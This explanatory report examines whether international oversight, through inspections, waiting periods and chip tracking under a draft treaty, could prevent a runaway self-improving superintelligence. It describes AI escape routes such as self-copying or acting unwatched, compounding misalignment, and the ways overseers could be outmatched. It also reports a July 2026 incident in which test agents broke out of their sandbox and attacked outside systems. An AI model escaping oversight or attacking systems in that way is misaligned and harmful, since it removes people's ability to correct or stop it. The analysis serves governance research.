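# Can international oversight prevent a superintelligent AI from escaping control and recursively self-improving?

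## The question and the two opposing arguments

Under international oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), states would monitor and inspect one another's AI development and enforce rules on it, either directly or through a common body. No body with such powers exists today. Since 2023 AI companies, researchers and former heads of international organisations have called for one. They fear that AI systems could take over the work of building better AI systems and produce one that people could neither understand nor stop. Some sceptics doubt that inspectors could restrain such a system, while others doubt that rival governments would let the inspectors in.

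### The main terms

A superintelligence is an AI system substantially more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, which in turn do the same, with little or no human work. A company can use AI heavily in its research without achieving recursive self-improvement. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, while people still chose the problems and decided which results to trust. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might become able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

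Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. It requires no malice, because training rewards what developers can measure, and a system can learn something close to what they wanted but not the same. Self-improvement makes misalignment more dangerous because a flawed model would shape the next one. Favaro and Clark describe a future in which today's rare cases of misalignment compound from model to model until people lose control.

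An AI system has escaped when it acts or runs where its developer can no longer observe or stop it. It might copy itself to outside machines, or stay on the developer's own machines and act through the network unwatched. Loss of control is the wider condition in which no human institution can steer, correct or shut down an AI system. An escape doesn't always lead to loss of control, because people may catch and delete a weak system that has escaped. People could also lose control of a system that hasn't escaped. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in November 2026 that even a system built to follow instructions could become hard to control once people can no longer understand its decisions, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

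US government documents from late 2026 that mention "super intelligence" may have nothing to do with machines that outthink people. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "Artificial Intelligence". The text of the order, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same meaning that US law already gives to "artificial intelligence", which includes very ordinary software. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains that the order binds only the executive branch and that statutes keep the old term. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* notes that Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, did mean machines that outthink people when he wrote in November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving".

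### Training, inference, chips and algorithms

A present-day AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training creates or changes a model by processing huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the outputs improve by some measure. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. Both run on AI chips, specialised processors that developers install in data centres by the tens of thousands. Analysts often count these chips in equivalents of the H100, a chip made by the US company Nvidia, and measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations.

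Algorithms are the methods used to train and run a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability they get from a given amount of computation, and improving it multiplies what existing hardware can do. If a new method halves the computation needed for a result, a developer with 10,000 chips can do what used to take 20,000.

Self-improvement could therefore take two routes. AI systems could help people make more and better chips, which requires factories, power stations and a lot of time. Or they could find better algorithms for the chips a company already owns, which researchers call software-only acceleration. The second route is harder to inspect, because inspectors can count chips but may have no way to detect a new algorithm that fits on a few pages.

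In either case, the AI "researchers" are inference runs of a finished model, and their discoveries go into training the next one. A developer can start this loop by using a model inside the company (internal deployment), often before the public or a regulator knows the model exists.

### Where the proposal came from

The worry predates the AI industry. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone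 would build it in the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*. Nobody did, but Good's reasoning did not depend on the date, and people still argue over it in much the same form.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He held that a system could be extremely capable and still pursue goals its makers would reject, and he divided possible safeguards into those that limit what a system can do and those that shape its goals.

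In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) brought the idea of an international inspection agency into the wider debate. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of the company's founders, modelled their proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Every AI project above some threshold of capability or computing power would be subject to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies would begin complying voluntarily, and individual countries would follow. The three also suggested an agreed limit on how fast capability at the frontier may grow each year. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea of such an agency, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning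 a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), though the paper itself forecasts a patchwork of institutions rather than a single agency.

Others want the work stopped. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the work. Early signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, to the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have now signed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, has even drafted an international agreement.

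Anthropic's June 2026 position falls between these two arguments. Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and they expect that Anthropic would use it if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. By September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down so that work on the risks can keep up.

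### Prevention, supervision and containment

To ask whether oversight can "prevent" a runaway AI is to ask about three jobs at once.

Prevention means that nobody builds a superintelligence. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments should take on this task now, without waiting for another warning shot. This kind of oversight has to restrain people in companies and governments, so it resembles arms control. Inspectors have to find the large projects, and states have to be willing to close them.

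Supervision lets development continue while an outside body monitors it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises one example, Amodei's proposal for a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance the next one, except for safety work. Altman and Brockman similarly propose requiring developers to have safeguards in place before their systems cross each successive threshold of intelligence. A supervisor has to judge systems that keep improving while it evaluates them. It also needs the power to stop a project that alarms it, because otherwise it can only report its concerns.

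Containment begins once a superintelligence exists. The overseer then has to deal with the system itself, and succeeds by keeping it confined, correctable or at least possible to switch off.

Evidence about one of these jobs often has little bearing on the others. Some computer scientists have offered proofs that no one can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. If they are right, a treaty on chips would work just as well as before, and the case for prevention would be stronger. Likewise, inspectors who had found every data centre could do little to help after an AI escaped.

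Supporters of oversight also disagree about what it should do. OpenAI's founders proposed an agency to supervise superintelligence but, in the same text, doubted that anyone could prevent it. They wrote that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Amodei also considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build superintelligence first. Miotti and the signatories of the 2025 statement think the main purpose of oversight should be to prevent superintelligence.

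### The case for oversight

As an argument about prevention and supervision, the case has four premises.

1. Recursive self-improvement needs resources that outsiders can see.
2. States can give a common body enough access to see them.
3. That body can act before the process becomes irreversible.
4. The main states will comply.

The scale of the hardware supports the claim about visible resources. OpenAI's founders thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make an agency workable. The four largest data-centre operators were on course to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*. Construction on that scale is hard to hide for long, but the activity inside the buildings is harder to observe. Favaro and Clark concede that training runs are far easier to conceal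 than missile silos and that the inputs to those runs have many ordinary uses.

Researchers also disagree about how much hardware limits would slow self-improvement. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, thinks a shortage of computing power might not slow software-only acceleration until its late stages. The research institute Epoch AI replies that acceleration would stall early if research needs both computing power and thinking, and more of one can't make up for too little of the other. If Davidson is right, inspectors would learn least from counting chips during the phase they most need to catch.

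Access is part of verification, which is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement. Anthropic provided a small example in October 2026, when it agreed to independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which would have been hard to learn from satellite images. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outside examiners with standing access comparable to that of staff. But a government that let a rival power inspect its most valuable laboratories would be taking a much larger step than a company that admits an American nonprofit.

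The premise about timing depends on where the point of no return lies. One reasonable definition is the moment when shutting down the known projects would no longer restore control, perhaps because a capable system has escaped or because its methods have spread to people outside the agreement. Waiting periods are an attempt to keep some distance from that point. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for a law. He calls his company's measures experiments.

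People who think states would comply with oversight usually cite precedent. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, point to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world has already governed. These cases show that states sometimes accept intrusion when they fear the alternative more. It is less clear whether they fear uncontrolled superintelligence enough to accept it, and the dialogue on AI that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 falls far short of mutual inspection.

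The argument requires all four premises to be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). They are probably not independent, since states that can monitor one another's data centres have less reason to cheat, and this raises the figure. Oversight could still be worthwhile if one of the premises is false. Inspectors who miss small projects may still slow the large ones, and that extra time may be most of what oversight can achieve.

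### The sceptical case

Sceptics make two separate arguments, and each has its own premises. One concerns ability:

1. To oversee a system, people must understand its conduct well enough to notice when it goes wrong.
2. People cannot reliably do this with a system much more capable than they are.
3. Self-improvement widens the capability gap, the difference in ability between the system and its overseers, faster than the overseers can catch up.
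4. At some point, therefore, oversight continues in form only, and the overseers may not know that they have passed it.

OpenAI itself endorsed the premise about understanding. In an update for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, it wrote that its alignment methods relied on human supervision and would not work for superintelligence, because people could not reliably supervise systems "much smarter than us". It aimed to solve this problem within four years, partly by building an automated researcher to work on it. The statement is therefore evidence about the methods of 2023 and doesn't prove that better ones are impossible.

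The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a stronger version, in which systems that constantly rewrite themselves become mathematically illegible to their operators and new models arrive within seconds. That speed is hard to believe while training a frontier model still takes weeks in a large data centre. The illegibility is a more serious worry. Favaro and Clark allow that developers may never build tools that show whether misalignment is shrinking or growing from one model to the next.

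The other argument concerns will, and it would apply even if the technology were perfectly controllable:

1. Whoever continues while others pause may gain a decisive lead.
2. No state can be confident that its rivals have really paused.
3. Building the means to check, and the trust to rely on them, takes longer than the time available.
4. States will therefore stay out of an agreement, or join it and cheat.

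Much of this argument comes from people who want an agreement. Favaro and Clark call the incentive to secretly defect "enormous". They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, as proof that verification can work, but they add that such regimes took decades to build: "We don't have that long." The IAEA's record is also mixed. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model* reports that North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors and quit the agency, and that budget cuts have made it hard to keep up with inspections.

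The two arguments call for different replies. If overseers are outmatched, goodwill between governments cannot make a superintelligence safe to supervise. Better science would help, as would a decision not to build one. But better science will not give inspectors access if states refuse to cooperate. Governments that accepted the argument about ability might also become more willing to cooperate. A lead in AI is worth having only to a state that expects to control what it builds, so a government that doubted it could keep control would have less reason to race and more reason to want its rivals inspected. Whether governments are convinced early enough may depend more on what they see AI systems do than on any argument.

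## How self-improvement could speed up, and how much time it would leave

The case for oversight depends on an international body being able to act before self-improvement becomes irreversible. That in turn depends on how quickly AI systems might improve one another and how early anyone outside the company developing them would notice.

### The feedback loop

Researchers at an AI company propose better algorithms, test them in experiments and build the successful ones into the next model. AI systems already do part of this work. Suppose they could do all of it, at a company whose stock of chips stays the same. The loop would then run as follows:

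1. Copies of the current model run on the company's chips and do research.
2. The research yields better algorithms.
3. The same chips can now run more copies of the model, or a more capable one.
4. This larger or better workforce does research faster, and the loop starts again.

Automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, because AI systems can be copied and run in parallel. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a 28 September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others.

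More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, however, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in six weeks, and later doublings come faster still. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the one before.

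### How the doublings add up

Eth and Davidson capture this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. They also count gains in capability, treating an improvement as a doubling if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

One doubling of software therefore takes 1/r doublings of total research, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. Each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers available for the next one, so the next one lasts 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long. The doublings get shorter when r is above 1 and longer when it is below 1.

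The table shows how long it would take to reach a given number of doublings if the first took three months. The figures illustrate the formula and are not forecasts.

| Doublings | Total gain in efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 8 times | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 6 | 64 times | 3.6 years | 18 months | 11 months |
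| 10 | 1,024 times | 13 years | 30 months | 13 months |

At r = 1.5 the tenth doubling takes 11 days, while at r = 0.7 it takes more than three and a half years. If r stayed at 1.5 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 months. That is impossible, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware, though they don't know how far away those limits are. A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), treats the distance to those limits as a separate unknown, along with the size of the initial speed-up from automation.

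The initial speed matters because the length of every later doubling scales with the first. In Eth and Davidson's example, the first doubling takes one month, and software improves about 30-fold in just under a year even at r = 0.7. They call this case a "fizzle", but it would happen when AI systems could already do all of AI research, so overseers might face a very difficult first year before progress slowed.

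### What r might be

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite a central estimate of 1.4 from Epoch AI, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Most of these figures measure only efficiency, so Eth and Davidson adjust them upwards for gains in capability and for improvements made after the main training run, reaching a best guess of roughly 1 to 4.

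They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because all historical progress happened while computing power was growing. This range includes both the runaway case and the fizzle. They put the probability of a runaway at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can fully automate AI research, the stock of chips stays fixed and society does not intervene.

The reason for the cut, and the main objection to the whole scenario, is that new algorithms have to be tested, and tests use chips. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that a thousand people used before may spend most of their time waiting for results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

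Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In their basic model, researchers substitute for it well, which runaway self-improvement would require. In a second model, built around frontier experiments, they substitute poorly. Which model is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and the data don't settle that.

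Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. They add that small experiments can stand in for large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. They also argue that plentiful AI labour could catch design flaws before an experiment starts and stop the experiment once the result is clear. But they concede that researchers may have been finding easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and that these would run out if the hardware stopped growing. Nobody has yet observed r at the frontier with the number of chips held fixed, so every estimate for that case is partly a guess.

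Training also takes time, since frontier runs can last months and a new model can't be put to work until its run ends. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into eight months. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the path from full automation to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long.

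The length of this cycle may matter to overseers more than r does. In a mathematical study of the most explosive scenarios, the philosopher Toby Ord finds that growth cannot run away towards infinity unless the time each cycle takes falls rapidly towards zero. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a model in which improvements take effect only after a delay. In his model, extra research effort speeds up self-improvement only up to a limit set by the length of the development cycle. For instance, if each gain produces a further gain twice as large, the gains can double at most once per cycle.

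A compulsory wait between models, such as Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days, would therefore slow the loop even if nobody knew the value of r. It would work less well if developers could improve a system without training a new model, because a rule that applied only to new models would miss those improvements. Eth and Davidson list several, including better prompts and better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or work with other copies of itself.

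### The time condition

Oversight can succeed only if overseers detect the acceleration, decide what to do and act before the point of no return.

Suppose the point of no return is the tenth doubling in the table, an arbitrary choice. If outsiders notice the acceleration after the third doubling, they have about 12 years left at r = 0.7 but less than six months at r = 1.5. If they notice after the sixth, they have almost ten years at r = 0.7 and less than ten weeks at r = 1.5.

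An agency might receive reports every three months, need two months to agree on a response and take another month to carry it out. If the first sign appeared just after a report, the agency would need six months in all. That is easily fast enough at r = 0.7 but slightly too slow at r = 1.5, even with the early warning. At r = 1.5, the last four doublings, a 16-fold gain, could all happen between two reports.

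An agency could save time by deciding in advance. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies agree not to exceed a set pace of software progress, such as five times the recent rate, until specific protections are in place. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the September paper calls for governments to prepare emergency plans before any acceleration starts.

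Getting the first visible sign earlier is harder. In Burtsev's model, the loop becomes self-amplifying when the gains it feeds back outweigh the growing difficulty of research, but at first this change looks like ordinary progress. A company can also progress quickly without a self-amplifying loop by hiring more people and buying more chips. An overseer who watched only benchmark scores could therefore miss a real runaway or raise a false alarm.

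Burtsev also extends the model to several organisations that learn from one another. Together they can cross the threshold even if none would cross it alone, because one company's discovery speeds up the next company's research. Inspectors who examined each company separately might therefore miss the runaway, which is a reason to pool measurements across companies and countries.

An incident in July 2026 showed that even the company running AI agents can be slow to detect their escape. More than 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI did not notice until one of the targets began tracking the attack. The agents were trying to pass a test and had no plan to improve themselves, but the same delay would have left an overseer less time to respond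 if they had.

### Measurements of AI doing AI research

The share of research done by AI systems has risen quickly. According to Anthropic figures cited by GovAI, AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

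OpenAI has also published figures on how much its researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. In a chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from close to zero in February to about $600 by late August. Most of the rise came after late July, and Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Cunningham and colleagues quote an earlier OpenAI statement that the share of research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

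These figures come from the companies themselves and measure how much they use AI, not how much faster they progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 35% faster. METR found a larger effect in November: Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, perhaps because AI also speeds up the work that people still lead. But even a doubled pace does not show whether the loop can sustain itself, because a one-time speedup can happen with r below 1.

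Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. In their model, the answer depends on how much an improvement in algorithms raises AI capability, how much that capability adds to research, and how much the extra research improves algorithms. If the product of these three effects is greater than one, the acceleration sustains itself. Full automation of research is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

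They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They put the return on research, which plays the same role as r, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. At that return, the loop sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain also doubles research effort, which is an increase of roughly 15% per point.

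Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point gained on the index actually raises productivity by 9%. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 thought Claude made them four times as productive, whereas studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit. Claude models gained 16 points on the index in between, and 9% per point compounds to a fourfold increase. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration.

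This conclusion could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would put the threshold further away. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they believe the effect is growing. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last nine of the 16 points, the recent rate would already be at the threshold.

The assumed speed of algorithmic progress matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold improvement each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold. Using the higher figure in their formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the measured 9%. However, OpenAI's rapid increase in the use of agents suggests that research effort is now growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. The calculation is useful for identifying which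 numbers to collect, but an overseer can't yet use it to determine whether the industry has passed the threshold.

### The dispute over speed

Few of the researchers in this debate claim to know that runaway self-improvement will happen. The September paper says years of progress could shrink into months or less, and GovAI's summary describes the evidence for this as preliminary. According to InfoCom, the paper also acknowledges that hardware shortages, diminishing returns or tasks that resist automation could slow or prevent this acceleration.

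Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is more confident. In lectures after the July attack, he said he expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. He thinks developers should probably slow down now so that they have the means to stop later.

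Those who expect slower progress mostly argue that self-improvement will be limited by whatever AI cannot improve. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this would produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose that AI can make one part of training more efficient but not another, and that the total cost is the sum of the two. Once the first part costs very little, the second makes up almost the entire total, and further work on the first saves almost nothing. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient.

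AI may also improve mainly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as speeding up code, and remain weaker at choosing which ideas to pursue. Some evidence counts against relying on this weakness. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by people and Claude, in which the models released in 2025 did better than people half the time and a 2026 model did so 64% of the time. In a July note published by METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's group wrote that they did not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

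The policy writer Dean Ball describes a wide range of plausible outcomes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026). In his conservative scenario, noticeably better models arrive every one to two months instead of every three to four. In his most extreme scenario, superintelligence arrives between a few months and a couple of years after automated research begins in earnest. He thinks something in between is most likely. Even the conservative scenario would leave an overseer only weeks to assess each model before the next one appeared.

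### What outsiders could see

Software-only acceleration can happen without changing a company's power use or chip purchases. A busy data centre may draw about the same power whether its chips are answering customers' questions or running automated researchers. The number of chips does limit how many automated researchers the company can run, though better algorithms keep raising that limit.

The number of agents doing research would be far more informative. Developers can count them in their own records, but outsiders know only what the companies choose to publish. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on running models for research. They also found little data on the computing power used to train models released since 2024, and they would need that data to measure how fast algorithms are improving.

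Model releases are public, and Ball notes that the gap between them had already fallen to three or four months, from six to nine. But a company can improve its internal models several times between releases, and Ball adds that it may have marketing reasons not to give each improvement a new version number.

The wider economy could be an equally poor guide. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but its value for most other work rises slowly. Customers might then notice little change, and economic statistics might show little, just when an overseer would most want a warning.

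The September paper therefore recommends that governments require companies to report how much of their research AI has automated, how fast their systems are improving, how they divide their research spending, and how far they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Someone would also have to check the reports. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to document how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from models used only internally. Hyperdimensional notes that neither law provides a way to verify that a company follows its own plans, which Ball compares to making companies publish their accounts without auditors.

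## Tracking AI chips and limiting training runs

An overseer can count a company's AI chips without access to its research records. Frontier AI development takes thousands of these chips, which are specialised and expensive (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025). Few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the great majority, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only ASML builds the lithography machines that print those processors, and two or three other companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need.

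These figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with a detailed plan for monitoring chips. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people went on using today's models. The treaty would also restrict research on algorithms, but its inspectors would spend most of their time on chips.

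### The limits on training

The draft sorts new training runs by the total computation they use:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

Existing models have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so a treaty couldn't stop people from using them, but it might stop people from changing them much.

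Developers already train models above the ban's threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit the computation used in training instead. They describe their numbers as guesses, and set them low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and too high a limit could be disastrous.

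A second rule would bar anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared and monitored site. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a training run might use half of that capacity. Sixteen of them would therefore perform about 8 × 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, a small unmonitored cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP, the level where monitoring should begin, in about two weeks, and 10^24 FLOP, the level where the ban applies, in about four years. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but twice as fast, the times fall to about one week and two years.

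The table uses the faster arithmetic. The last column shows when Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered clusters of each size, measured from the day the treaty takes effect.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
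| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

States would register clusters of most sizes just before the clusters could finish a banned run, but the largest could finish one in an afternoon. Knowing where the chips are at those sites is of little use without also knowing what they are doing. The schedule also shows how hard it would be to register the smallest clusters. The treaty text gives states 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, while the appendix allows until the second year for the smallest.

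### Finding old chips and following new ones

A site with 100,000 H100 chips is large, gives off a lot of heat and uses as much electricity as a small city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect finding those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. Large secret sites might be hidden inside factories that use similar amounts of power, so they suggest that inspectors may have to visit every aluminium smelter.

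To find smaller clusters, authorities would rely on records and investigations. They could require owners to report their chips, compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records, pay owners to hand chips over, and run sting operations against illegal traders. These methods suit a government looking for chips on its own territory. Foreign inspectors have fewer of them and face a harder problem, because the government they are inspecting may be hiding its own chips. They could check samples of the sales records, watch the black market and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret state programme has probably bought its chips through channels that investigators could trace.

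Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory through packaging and assembly to a declared site. Member states would give 14 days' notice before moving any chip. Broken chips might be repaired, so states would treat them as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Members would not normally sell chips to countries outside the treaty. The coalition could also cap yearly production to keep any member from building up a stockpile before leaving. China's growing chip industry would give inspectors more factories to cover, but Scher and colleagues still consider the supply chain narrow enough to monitor.

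*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey of verification methods, also recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. It concludes that governments could immediately begin sending inspectors to data centres to count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. The vast majority of the other methods in the survey first need years of research and development.

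Smuggling has already put some chips out of reach. The draft treaty estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China, though it cites no source. Even if the lower figure is right and inspectors recover 99% of those chips, 1,000 would remain, and someone who gathered them in one place could finish a banned run in 12 days. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that a treaty that tracked only new chips would fail however quickly new ones outnumbered the old, because the absolute number of hidden chips is what matters. If inspectors couldn't prevent smuggling, the fallback would be to ban the production of AI chips, which would stop new chips from being smuggled but would do nothing about those already hidden.

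### The American rule on overseas data centres

No treaty of this kind exists, but US export controls show how governments control chips in practice. From the early 2020s, the US tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of those chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there rented out the chips' computing power to Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export.

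In November 2026, BIS issued a rule to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,824 units each.

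That is 47 times the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored chips. Under the table's assumptions, a Chinese company that rented chips just under the American threshold could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. The two limits have different purposes, since the US government wants to restrict large-scale computing by its rivals and places no ceiling on training by American companies.

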